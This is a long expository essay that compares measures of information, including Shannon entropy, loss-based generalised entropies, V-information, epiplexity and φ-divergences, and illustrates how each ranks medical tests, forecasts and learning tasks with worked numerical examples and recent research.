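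| Forecast for one, two and three stars | Worst expected log loss (bits) | Worst expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026, 0.147, 0.826 (Shannon's rule) | 0.773 | 0.324 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.8 (Brier rule) | infinite | 0.320 |

On this reading, the zero in the Brier forecast no longer looks like a mistake. Every one-star rating needs extra three-star ratings to keep the average at 2.8, which makes the ratings easier to forecast. If a is the share of one-star ratings, the forecast 0, 0.2 and 0.8 has an expected Brier loss of 0.32 − 0.8a, so the worst case is that nobody gives one star. The forecaster is guarding against that case and need not believe that one-star ratings are impossible. This gains little here, since Shannon's forecast has a worst-case Brier loss only about 1% higher.

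The negative correlation between the two coins is a hedge of the same kind. The Brier forecast has an expected loss of 0.670 however the coins are connected. The forecast that treats them as independent has an expected loss of 0.664 if they are independent, and 0.692 if they never both land tails. Pressé and colleagues are right to object that no evidence supports the correlation if the forecast states a belief, but a precaution under the Brier loss doesn't need that evidence.

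Under zero-one loss, the distribution alone doesn't determine what the forecaster should guess. Suppose the clinic's average is 2.3. The rule for this loss gives one, two and three stars probabilities of 0.133, 0.433 and 0.433, so two and three stars are tied. Grünwald and Dawid show that the forecaster should guess three stars two-thirds of the time and two stars otherwise, which gives a 56.7% chance of error for any true distribution with that average. A forecaster who always guessed three stars could be wrong 70% of the time, and one who always guessed two could be wrong every time.

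Under this reading, people who know how their forecast will be scored and want to limit their worst-case loss should maximise the entropy that corresponds to their own loss function. They don't need to settle which entropy is unbiased. The reading doesn't help scientists who want to state what they believe and have no particular loss function in mind. They still have to decide whether to accept strong independence or another condition that singles out log loss. The reading also doesn't show which distribution describes a magnet or a cloud of cold atoms, which physicists have to find out by measurement.

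It also leaves open whether people should guard against the worst case. Grünwald and Dawid take no side, and they warn that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayes's rule, whichever loss a person uses. Someone who follows Shannon's rule gives two stars a probability of 1/3 before learning the clinic's average. If they then learn any average other than exactly 2, they lower that probability, for example to 0.310 if the average is 2.3 and to 0.147 if it is 2.8. Bayes's rule doesn't let people expect a probability to fall whatever they learn, so this person must have been certain from the start that the average was 2. The Brier rule keeps the probability at 1/3 for averages between 1⅓ and 2⅔ and lowers it outside that range, so it has the same problem if extreme averages are possible.

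People with relevant experience can use it to avoid the conflict. If the records of similar clinics suggest that every value of a from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely, the chances of one, two and three stars are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. Shannon's rule gives a one-star chance of about half that 0.05, and the Brier rule gives zero.

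## Learning with limited computing power

Every measure so far assumes that people can draw any conclusion their evidence supports, however long the calculation takes. Encryption is a case where this assumption fails. Suppose a spy intercepts an army's messages, half of which concern an attack. Reading an unencrypted message tells the spy whether it concerns an attack, which is 1 bit of information. The army uses public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message but lets only the holder of a private key decrypt it quickly. Each encrypted message can come from only one original, since otherwise the holder of the key couldn't recover it. A spy with unlimited time could therefore encrypt every possible message until one matched, so the encrypted text also carries 1 bit about the topic, even though a real spy without the key can only guess it.

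### Restricting the forecaster

Mutual information is the largest drop in expected log loss that evidence can give a forecaster who may use any forecasting rule. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restricted the forecaster to a class of rules, V, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain design. They called the result predictive V-information:

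V-information from X to Y = lowest expected log loss without X − lowest expected log loss with X

Both minimums run over the rules in V. If V contains every rule, V-information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that forecasters can ignore the evidence, so that any forecast they could make after seeing X they could also make without it. Evidence then never makes the best forecast worse, so V-information is never negative.

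If V contains only programs that the spy can run in a reasonable time, the plain text carries 1 bit about the topic and the encrypted text carries almost none. Decryption therefore creates V-information, whereas processing can't create mutual information, by the data processing inequality. The inequality relies on people being able to do any processing themselves, but some processing takes more computing power than they have.

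The same thing happens with much simpler limits. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and Y is whether they land differently. The two coins together determine Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose the forecaster can only use logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each coin that lands heads and converts the total into a probability. No weights do better than a constant forecast of 50%, because neither coin alone gives any evidence about Y and a weighted sum can't represent whether the coins differ. The V-information is therefore 0. If a friend reports only whether the coins differ, the V-information rises to 1 bit, although the forecaster had already seen both coins. Xu and colleagues point out that deep learning depends on this effect, since a network turns raw pixels into features from which a very simple rule can predict the label.

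Unlike mutual information, V-information can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from a long enough product. The pair of primes and the product determine each other, so by Shannon's measure each gives complete information about the other. A forecaster with limited time, however, can compute the product from the primes but learn almost nothing about the primes from the product.

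Xu and colleagues put this to use in sorting the frames of 20-frame videos of moving digits. When the digits moved by fixed rules, each frame determined the others, so every pair had the same mutual information, and it couldn't be used to sort them. V-information, computed with a neural network that predicts images, generally fell as the frames got further apart, which let the researchers recover the order of frames less than nine apart.

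### Squared error and maximum entropy as special cases

Restricting the forecaster can turn log loss into other familiar measures. Suppose every forecast must be a bell curve with a variance of 1/2, and the forecaster chooses only its centre, m. When the true value is y, the log loss in natural units is

(y − m)² + a constant

so minimising log loss means minimising squared error. Without evidence, the lowest expected loss is the variance of Y plus the constant. If the centre must be a linear function of X, the evidence lowers the loss by the variance that linear regression explains. V-information is then R-squared, the share of the variance explained, multiplied by the variance of Y. If Y has a variance of 4 and the best line leaves an average squared error of 1, R-squared is 0.75 and the V-information is 3. Like squared error, this V-information depends on the units of Y, but R-squared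 does not.

Another class of forecasts recovers Jaynes's rule. If a forecaster of the clinic's star ratings can only announce probabilities that change by the same factor with each additional star, their lowest expected log loss is 0.773 bits, the maximum entropy of any rating distribution with the clinic's average.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for images and other data with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently simple class of forecasters, the estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. They also tried to infer which genes regulate which from 660 simulated measurements of 20 genes. V-information with a cubic curve as the forecaster did better than four standard estimators of mutual information, partly because it can capture the direction of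 regulation, which mutual information can't.

### What does a language model know about grammar?

Researchers had a similar problem when they studied what grammatical information language models encode. A language model turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In probing, a researcher freezes the model and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict something from the representation, such as whether the word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the researcher concludes that the representation encodes the part of speech. But a powerful probe might learn the grammar on its own instead of reading it from the representation. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word in a vocabulary an arbitrary label and found that large probes learned these labels too. Many researchers therefore preferred simple probes.

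Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued the opposite in 2020. They treated probing as estimating the mutual information between the representation and the part of speech. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so on this view researchers should train the best one they can, however complex it is.

The data processing inequality then makes the original question trivial. The model computes its representations from the sentence, so they can't carry more information about grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that the representations carry exactly as much if no two sentences have the same one. The same is true of an untrained network with random settings, as long as it keeps sentences distinct, so Shannon's measure can't distinguish such a network from a model that has learned grammar.

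The researchers wanted to know what a representation makes easy to use, and V-information can measure this once they choose V, the set of allowed forecasters. If V contains only linear classifiers, a trained model's representation can carry far more V-information about nouns than the raw text or the random network. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes a refinement, proposed by Hewitt and others in 2021, that measures how much the evidence adds to something the forecaster already has. A representation can add V-information to the sentence it was computed from, although it never adds Shannon information.

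Zhang and colleagues used such measures to look for flaws in datasets. In one widely used collection of tweets, the text of a tweet gives a small language model 0.649 bits of information about whether the tweet is hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. The offensive words alone give it 0.563 bits. A program can do well on this collection by looking for offensive words, so the collection is a poor test of whether a program recognises hate speech.

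### Two uses from 2026

Online sellers may now write for AI systems as well as for people. To measure this, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026, *Mecha-nudges for Machines*) collected over six million product listings from the marketplace Etsy. They had one language model select or pass over each listing, and balanced the sample so that both choices were equally common. They then trained a second model to predict the choice from the text. Listings from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 carried 0.645 bits of information about the choice that the second model could use, out of a possible 1. Later listings carried 0.143 bits more. If the first model always gives the same answer to the same text, the Shannon mutual information between text and choice is 1 bit in both periods and does not reflect this change.

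Frey and Ethayarajh also asked people how predictable their own choices would be from the listings, and found a change of −0.015 bits (95% interval −0.044 to 0.014). When a model reworded old listings without changing the facts, the gain was only 0.019 bits, so AI writing style doesn't explain the increase. The data are observational and can't show that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it.

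The other study examines when two neural networks represent the same things. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image-recognition networks. For each pair, they measured how well they could reconstruct one layer's numbers from the other's using rotations, rotations with a uniform stretch, or any linear map plus a constant shift. Every pair looked more alike as they allowed more flexible conversions. Two layers can therefore look different to an observer who can only rotate and almost identical to one who can use any linear map.

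Their framework therefore "rejects the notion of an off-the-shelf, universal similarity metric", and users have to choose V to suit their purpose. Almudévar and Ortega regard this freedom as useful, but it also means that two researchers who choose different classes can reach opposite conclusions about the same networks. The study covers only image networks, and none of them are transformers, the type most language models use.

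### Separating structure from apparent randomness

V-information measures how well a learner can predict with the best rule in a class, but not how much the learner had to learn to find that rule. A learner can end up with the same log loss on two datasets after learning far more from one than from the other. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much the learner absorbs.

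They start from a way of describing data in two parts, known as the minimum description length principle. A sender first transmits a program, P, that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The sender then transmits the actual data in a code based on those probabilities, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits. The best program minimises

length of the program + expected log₂(1/P(X))

Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit. The length of the best one is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the regularities worth storing in the program. That program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to a learner with that much computing time.

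A million fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. Their time-bounded entropy is a million bits. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy, because a short program predicts them. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 binary digits and the output has a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. To a fast learner, a fixed calculation therefore appears to have created nearly a million bits of randomness. The proof assumes that such generators exist. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption,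 which nobody has proved.

### Estimating epiplexity from training loss

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. In their simpler estimate, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first training example using the network's current predictions, which takes as many bits as the log loss on that example. Both then train their networks on the example and move on to the next. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. They estimate the size of the network's knowledge as the total number of bits sent minus the number the data would have taken if both had started with the trained network.

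The estimate equals the area under the loss curve above its final level. If the loss on five successive examples is 10, 6, 4, 4 and 4 bits, the estimate is 6 + 2, or 8 bits. Random data give a flat curve and an estimate of zero. Simple data give a curve that drops at once and then stays flat, so the estimate is small. The estimate is large when the loss declines steadily over many examples.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, so the result need not be an upper limit on anything, and the argument doesn't show that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. They also use a stricter method, in which a second network, the student, learns from examples that the first network generates. Each step adds roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the first network's predictions from the student's, and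 the total is the length of an explicit code for the student. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two mostly rank similar datasets in the same order, though this isn't guaranteed.

### Three rules that differ by a few symbols

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. To compare three of these rules, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row, and estimated the epiplexity and entropy of 100 million cells of output.

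| Rule | Next value of a cell | Shannon entropy of the final row, given the start | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | 0 | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, or the opposite if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | 0 | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, or the opposite if either neighbour is 1 | 0 | Medium | High |

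The starting row determines the final row under every rule, so by Shannon's measure there is no uncertainty about the final row once the starting row is known. Under rule 15, the final row is the starting row shifted by 48 places, and the networks soon learned this. Under rule 30, the loss never fell. Under rule 54, which produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, the loss fell slowly throughout training.

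The results describe these networks better than they describe fast programs in general. A few lines of code can simulate any of the rules exactly with 48 × 64, or 3,072, cell updates, which is far less computing than a transformer uses. Under the formal definition, that short program would be the best one at any reasonable time limit, and both quantities would be small for all three rules. Finzi and colleagues list the use of a single kind of network among their possible errors and mostly expect such errors to be minor, but here the choice of network decides the result.

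In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly, and others to write out 16 intermediate rows first. As computing power increased, the direct networks initially absorbed more structure and the estimated epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks did better and the epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these networks had learned to simulate the rule. So a learner with little computing power may need to know about many kinds of moving pattern, but with more it needs only the rule. For natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect extra computing power to reveal more structure within any realistic budget.

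### The same chess games in two orders

Under Shannon's measure, the entropy of the first item a learner reads plus the remaining entropy of the second is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues proved that this fails for learners with limited computing time if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also trained networks on eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton. The networks reached the Shannon limit when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but always fell short of it in the other direction.

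In a more natural case, Finzi and colleagues took chess games from Lichess and wrote each one with the moves either before or after the final board. Working out the board from the moves is simple, but predicting the moves from the board requires inferring how the position arose. They trained networks with between 1 million and 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters. The board-first order had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets, where the networks probably learned only surface patterns common to both orders.

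They then gave networks from both groups further training on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples for each. Both groups did about equally well at finding the best moves in difficult chess puzzles, but the networks that had read the board first were significantly more accurate at sorting positions into nine bands according to who was winning and by how much.

Finzi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a learner can reuse the structure it absorbs. But the board-first networks had also practised what the sorting task requires, which is to start with a board and produce something that follows from it, and this could explain the result. Separating the two explanations would require two datasets that differ in epiplexity but resemble the new task equally.

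### Text, images and the choice of training data

Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using about 5 billion characters or pixels of each and the same computing budget. Epiplexity was a tiny share of the information in all three. Text had the most, then chess, then images, where over 99% of the information looked random. This fits the observation that training on text improves a model at many other tasks, including controlling robots, while training on images doesn't help as broadly.

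For larger datasets, they used published formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data. For a very large network trained on u tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), the loss in natural units is about

1.69 + (1.49 billion / u)^0.285

which is 4.1 bits per token after a billion tokens and 2.7 bits after a trillion. The area above the final loss comes to about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens, or 0.09 bits per token. The same calculation for images of 32 by 32 pixels gives about 5 billion bits. These figures use the simpler estimate, so they are probably several times too high, and the gap between text and images is more reliable than either number.

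A third piece of evidence comes from an existing method for choosing training data, which picks the kinds of text on which a model's loss is falling fastest. In tests with a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 125 billion tokens, this method led to better results on other tasks than ordinary sampling, and Finzi and colleagues found that the chosen data also had higher estimated epiplexity. The higher epiplexity is unsurprising, since a falling loss is nearly what the estimate measures, so the improvement on other tasks is the more useful evidence. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is relevant, so a high value doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task.

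### What the classical theory still guarantees

None of this contradicts Shannon's theorems. The data processing inequality concerns mutual information and holds regardless of anyone's computing power. Zhang and colleagues don't think useful features violate it, because in their view features create no new information and only make existing information more usable. Xu and colleagues do speak of creating information, but they accept the inequality as the right principle for communication. The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ over what to call the quantity that processing can increase.

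Shannon's measure also sets a limit for every learner, because no forecaster who sees X can bring the expected log loss for Y below the average entropy of Y given X. V-information can't exceed mutual information if V contains the correct forecast for someone who hasn't seen X. Without that condition, it can be far larger. Suppose Y is equally likely to be 10 or −10 and X reveals which. The mutual information is 1 bit. Before seeing X, a forecaster who can only announce bell curves with a variance of 1/2 does best by centring the curve on 0, far from both possible values. Seeing X then lowers the log loss by 100 nats, or about 144 bits. Most of this reduction comes from how poor the first forecast was, so an amount of V-information means little unless the reader knows which forecasts V contains.

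People who need to hide something have reason to prefer Shannon's measure, because if the mutual information between the hidden attribute and the released data is zero, no classifier can detect the attribute. Some designers of decision software instead try to remove traces of race or sex from the data by training until a chosen kind of classifier can no longer detect them. Xu and colleagues tested this on three standard datasets and found that it worked against the kind of classifier used in training but often failed against others. Cryptographers nevertheless settle for secrecy against opponents with limited computing power, because absolute secrecy requires a key as long as the message.

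A monist can add that claims about how easy information is to use are claims about the observer. Decrypting a message doesn't change which plans are consistent with it. On this view, mutual information measures how much there is to learn, and how much computation the learning takes is a separate question for the theory of computation. Shannon made a similar separation when he worked out the capacity of a noisy line without providing a practical code for it.

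AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a hard case for this position. It learned from the rules alone by playing against itself, setting tens of millions of adjustable numbers and reaching superhuman skill. The rules take only a few hundred bytes, so by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing. A monist can accept this, because someone with unlimited computing power could deduce perfect play from the rules. But nobody has that power, and a chess player who studies AlphaZero's games plainly learns something. Similarly, if the mutual information is the same for every layer of a network someone could read, or for every dataset they could train on, they need a measure that depends on the learner to choose between them.

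V-information and epiplexity keep log loss and vary the observer, which is a different kind of pluralism from varying the loss. The doctor who preferred test A to test B could do every calculation perfectly, and disagreed with Shannon's ranking only because some mistakes were worse than others. Someone who accepts the arguments for using only log loss could still need V-information to choose a representation, while someone with unlimited computing power could reject V-information as irrelevant and still need another loss to choose a test. The two kinds overlap for squared error, which is a loss in its own right but also results from using log loss with bell curves of fixed width. The general theory of loss-based information allows for both a choice of loss and a restricted class of rules.

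## What the measures have in common and where they differ

Bits, guessing chances, squared errors and maximal leakage come from different fields, but one theorem covers nearly all of them. Under this theorem, each measure it covers of the information from an experiment equals the reduction in Bayes risk under a corresponding loss, so choosing a measure amounts to choosing a loss.

### Two conditions and one family of divergences

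With only two possible states, a medical test amounts to two lists of probabilities for the same results, P for patients with the disease and Q for patients with the other condition. The more the lists differ, the more the test can reveal. In the 1960s the mathematician Imre Csiszár, and separately the statisticians Ali and Silvey, introduced a family of measures of this difference, the φ-divergences:

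φ-divergence of P from Q = Σ q φ(p/q)

The sum runs over the results, and p and q are a result's probabilities under P and Q. φ can be any convex function with φ(1) = 0, so a test scores zero if each result has the same probability under both conditions. Setting φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q.

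In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, Mark Reid and Robert Williamson build on a 1993 theorem by Österreicher and Vajda that connects these divergences to decisions. Let π be the prior probability of the disease and G the generalised entropy of a loss. The drop in Bayes risk from seeing the result is then the φ-divergence with

φ(t) = G(π) − (πt + 1 − π) × G(πt / (πt + 1 − π))

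Here t is the ratio p/q for a given result. By Bayes's rule, πt / (πt + 1 − π) is the probability of disease after that result, and πt + 1 − π is the overall frequency of the result divided by q. The formula therefore subtracts the risk after the test from the risk before it for each result. Conversely, for a given prior, every φ-divergence is the drop in Bayes risk for some loss.

Under zero-one loss with even odds, G(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the formula reduces to φ(t) = ½(1 − min(t, 1)). The resulting divergence is half the total variation distance, and it equals the reduction in the doctor's chance of naming the wrong condition. Test A comes back positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, so the distance is 0.6 and the chance of error falls by 0.30. For test B the distance is 0.3, and the chance of error falls by 0.15.

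| Loss at even odds | Matching divergence | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | Half the total variation distance | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Squared error | One-eighth of Σ (p − q)²/(p + q) | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| Log loss (bits) | Average of D(P‖M) and D(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q | 0.278 | 0.300 |
| A lopsided loss (bits) | D(P‖Q) | 1.200 | infinite |

The partner of log loss is mutual information, as in the third row. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* lists D(P‖Q) instead, but its own formula gives mutual information. D(P‖Q), in the last row, belongs to a loss with generalised entropy −2p log(p/(1 − p)), under which certainty that a patient has the disease is infinitely valuable and certainty that they don't is worth nothing extra. A researcher who compares tests by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each test's two lists of results is therefore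 not using Shannon's measure of information, even though the formula comes from the same theory.

### More states and fewer rules

García-García and Williamson, in *Divergences and Risks for Multiclass Experiments*, extended the link to more than two states. Williamson and Cranko (2024), in *Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge*, give a broader version. They first write each action as a row of losses, one for each state, with each loss multiplied by that state's prior probability. At even odds, the row for naming the disease is (0, ½) and the row for naming the other condition is (½, 0). For each result, the doctor multiplies each row by the probabilities of that result in the two states, adds up the products, and picks the row with the lowest total. After a positive result from test A, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are 0.1 for naming the disease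 and 0.4 for naming the other condition. The lowest total after a negative result is also 0.1, so the Bayes risk, the sum of the two, is 0.2.

Williamson and Cranko instead start with any convex set of rows that meets some technical conditions, and define the information in an experiment by choosing the best row for each result and summing over the results. This family contains the φ-divergences and most of their extensions to several states. Each member is also the negative of the Bayes risk of some decision problem, because the rows are the losses. In their words, "choosing one's measure of information is literally equivalent to choosing one's loss function".

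Some measures that appear to have no particular loss also fit this pattern. For a toss of a coin that is either fair or biased, the sum in the formula for maximal leakage is 1.4, which is twice the 0.7 chance of correctly guessing which kind it is after one toss when the two kinds are equally likely. Maximal leakage therefore ranks programs with the same possible secrets exactly as zero-one loss does when every secret is equally likely.

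Williamson and Cranko then restrict the decision rules a person may use. The information now depends on both the loss and the set of permitted rules, which machine learning researchers call the model class. V-information is the case where the loss is log loss and the permitted rules are the forecasts in V. The theorem covers only a finite number of states and assumes the true probabilities are known, so it does not show how to estimate these quantities from data.

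### Moving noise into the measure

Under the data processing inequality, information can't increase through a noisy step when the same measure is used before and after. Williamson and Cranko let the measure change and replace the inequality with an equality, in which the information in the noisy evidence under one measure equals the information in the clean evidence under another.

Noise in the evidence can be replaced by a restriction on the rules for acting on it, as the two-coin bag shows. To someone who must name the coin, a toss is worth 0.200 if they see it and 0.160 if they rely on a friend who misreports one toss in ten. If they see the toss themselves, but a random device swaps their answer for heads with their answer for tails one time in ten, the best they can achieve is again 0.160. For other losses, the noise blurs the losses themselves. Under log loss, the person would prepare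 one forecast for heads and one for tails and announce the wrong one a tenth of the time, which leaves 0.085 bits, the same as the friend's report. Williamson and Cranko relate this to a 1995 result by Bishop, who showed that adding noise to a program's training examples has much the same effect as penalising overly complex rules.

Noise in the states can also be expressed as a change in the measure, and it can change which test ranks higher by Shannon's measure. Hospitals often have to judge a test against patients' records, which contain mistakes. Suppose the records name the wrong condition for one patient in ten, whichever condition the patient has. Test A then provides 0.173 bits about the record and test B provides 0.159, although B provides more bits about the condition itself. By the equality, information about the record also measures what the tests show about the condition, but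 this measure differs from Shannon's. If p is the probability of disease, its generalised entropy is the Shannon entropy of 0.1 + 0.8p. This curve is much less steep near certainty than Shannon's, so test B's definite answers count for less.

A monist can point out that both pairs of figures are mutual informations, one pair about the condition and the other about the records, and that the hospital should prefer the pair about the condition. But the hospital may have only the records. Under squared error and zero-one loss, the mistakes in the records would shrink every test's score in the same proportion, to 64% and 80% respectively, and leave the ranking unchanged.

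Williamson and Cranko conclude that no sensible definition of information can ignore how people will use it. They take this view from DeGroot, who thought that people eventually act on what they learn and that their acts have consequences. They make the conclusion conditional, saying there is no reason to expect a single measure "as soon as one accepts there is no single canonical loss function". A committed monist doesn't accept that premise, and Bernardo and Jiao's group both gave reasons for treating log loss as canonical, at least for a scientist who only reports beliefs.

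The equivalence also doesn't show whether a measure or its matching loss is more basic. A monist can say that mutual information is basic and log loss is only the loss that matches it, but the same argument works for every other measure in the family.

### Shared arithmetic

Several properties that people associate with Shannon's measure belong to the whole family. *On the Structure of Information* describes a person's knowledge as a division of the possibilities into groups that they can tell apart. A finer division represents more knowledge, but in many pairs neither division is finer than the other. Given a loss, every division has a risk, and information is the reduction in risk from one division to a finer one. Entropy is the reduction from knowing nothing to knowing the answer. The additivity that DeGroot proved follows because the reductions along any chain of successively finer divisions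 add up to the total reduction.

The measures respond differently to small errors in the probabilities. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) shows that if a loss always lies between 0 and 1, a change in the probabilities alters the Bayes risk by at most the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities. Log loss has no upper limit, so this guarantee does not apply. If the probability of a disease rises from 0 to 0.001, Shannon entropy rises by 0.0114 bits, about 11 times the change in probability. If it rises from 0 to one in a million, entropy rises by about 21 times the change. Information measured in bits is therefore especially sensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare events.

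### Which measures can come from a decision

The link between φ-divergences and losses holds for a fixed prior, and the matching loss may change when the prior does. The economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, ask for more. They consider measures of the information in a single piece of news, which depend only on a person's probabilities before and after it. They call such a measure valid if one decision problem produces it for every starting belief. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

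- News that doesn't change the probabilities contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
- If a person receives two pieces of evidence, the expected total is the same in either order.

The distance that a probability moves is a natural measure of information, but it fails because the total depends on the order in which evidence arrives. If a doctor runs test A and then test B on a patient, the probability of disease moves by 0.396 in total on average. If the doctor runs B first, the average is 0.360, although the final evidence is the same. The average total is the same in either order for squared change (0.138) and for the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.495 bits). Frankel and Kamenica prove that no true distance between sets of probabilities is valid. This rules out impact, a measure from psychology based on how far the probabilities move. For any one starting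 probability, impact does match a decision in which the doctor treats the patient whenever the probability of disease exceeds that starting value. But the starting value changes as evidence arrives, so the matching decision changes too.

The third condition matters to anyone who pays for information. Suppose a consultant has run test A twice and earns a fee in proportion to how far the client's probability moves. Reporting both results together earns 0.300 on average, while reporting them one at a time earns 0.492. Frankel and Kamenica show that the valid measures are the only payment schemes that never reward holding back a result in this way.

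They also prove that a measure of uncertainty is valid exactly when it is concave and equals zero at certainty. Each valid measure of uncertainty has its own partner that measures the information in news, which is the measure DeGroot used for single results. Shannon entropy is therefore one legitimate choice among infinitely many, and Frankel and Kamenica find it in an unusual position. With two states, every valid measure is a weighted sum over yes-or-no decisions with different cutoffs, just as squared error and log loss are. They look at weights of the form

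r^γ (1 − r)^γ

where r is the cutoff, and γ is 0 for squared error and −1 for log loss. For any γ above −1, the weights have a finite total, so a person can read them as probabilities of facing each decision. At −1 the total becomes infinite.

A scientist who assigns probabilities to readers' cutoffs, and assumes the stakes are equal at every cutoff, can therefore come close to Shannon's measure but never reach it. Setting γ to −1/2 already favours extreme cutoffs, yet test A still has 33% of the value of a perfect test and B has 30%. B moves ahead only when γ is closer to −1. A monist can answer that the stakes vary in real decisions, and that readers who wait for near certainty may have more to lose.

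### Measures that fit badly

Ginebra, whose main condition is that a measure respect Blackwell's order, admits measures that Frankel and Kamenica exclude. For Ginebra, a measure of information captures how much the ratios between a result's probabilities under different states vary across results, which requires neither a prior nor a decision. Impact meets Ginebra's condition because adding noise never increases the expected change in a person's probabilities, even though no single measure of uncertainty gives impact as the difference in uncertainty before and after a result. So the claim that every measure encodes a loss is secure when the prior is fixed and the measure adds up over results, and less secure otherwise.

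Fisher information fits even less well. It is the average squared rate of relative change in the probability of the data as an unknown parameter changes. Ginebra points out that it may not exist and usually depends on the parameter's unknown value. It doesn't exist for tests A and B, because there is no continuous range between the disease and the other condition.

Where Fisher information exists, its ranking of experiments can depend on the unknown value the researcher is trying to estimate. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the share of a population that has an infection, and has one test kit. They can test one person, or mix samples from two people and learn whether at least one is infected. If the true share is 10%, the Fisher information is 11.1 for the single sample and 21.1 for the mixed one. If it is 80%, the values are 6.25 and 4.17. Mixing gives more Fisher information whenever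 the share is below two-thirds, but the researcher doesn't know the share in advance.

Fisher information is nevertheless closely related to the other measures. When two states are very nearly the same, every φ-divergence with a smooth φ is approximately a constant times the Fisher information times the squared difference between them. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time instead of 50%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.0002 in natural units, which is ½ × 4 × 0.01², where 4 is the Fisher information at 50%. The smooth divergences are therefore roughly proportional to one another for tiny differences, but generally not for large ones. Total variation doesn't follow this rule because its φ is not smooth.

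Kolmogorov complexity does not fit this scheme. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a string of symbols. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute them, while a typical run of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits. The definition does not involve probabilities, states or actions, so there is no Bayes risk to reduce and Williamson and Cranko's theorem does not apply. Kolmogorov complexity is also hard to use, because no program can compute it for every string and switching programming languages can change its value by up to a fixed amount.

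Kolmogorov complexity is a sensible measure of how much information a string contains, and it doesn't depend on who will read the string. A pluralist can fairly reply that it has a built-in use, storing the string in as little space as possible, but this stretches "use" well beyond a loss in a decision problem. For strings from a source with computable probabilities, the average complexity equals the Shannon entropy, up to an amount that depends on the source but not on the length of the strings.

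### The seven cases side by side

| Task | Loss | Observer | Did Shannon's measure rank correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending long messages, or betting and reinvesting | Code length or lost growth, both equivalent to log loss | Ideal coder or gambler, over a very long run | Yes |
| Choosing between two medical tests | Depends on the treatment | Doctor with one patient | Only for some doctors; it prefers B, and a doctor who must name the condition needs A |
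| Designing an experiment for unknown readers | Not specified | Scientist reporting beliefs | Yes, if merging outcomes that the evidence can't separate should not change its value |
| Choosing the next question | Wrong guesses | Student with one look, or a program with many labels to come | No for the plankton; yes for the faces game; for programs, only with the right target |
| Limiting a leak | The thief's chance of success | Thief with one or a few guesses | No; it rates the all-or-nothing program as safer |
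| Filling in a distribution | Whatever loss will score the forecast | Forecaster guarding against the worst case | Yes under log loss; other losses have their own rules |
| Learning with limited computing power | Log loss | Learner who can use only some rules | No; it rates plain and encrypted text as equal |

The failures have three sources. The doctor, the student and the thief have losses other than log loss. The learner has log loss but can't use every rule. The program that picked children's scans for an adult clinic measured information about the wrong quantity. Williamson and Cranko's theorem accounts for the loss and the rules but takes the quantity of interest as given.

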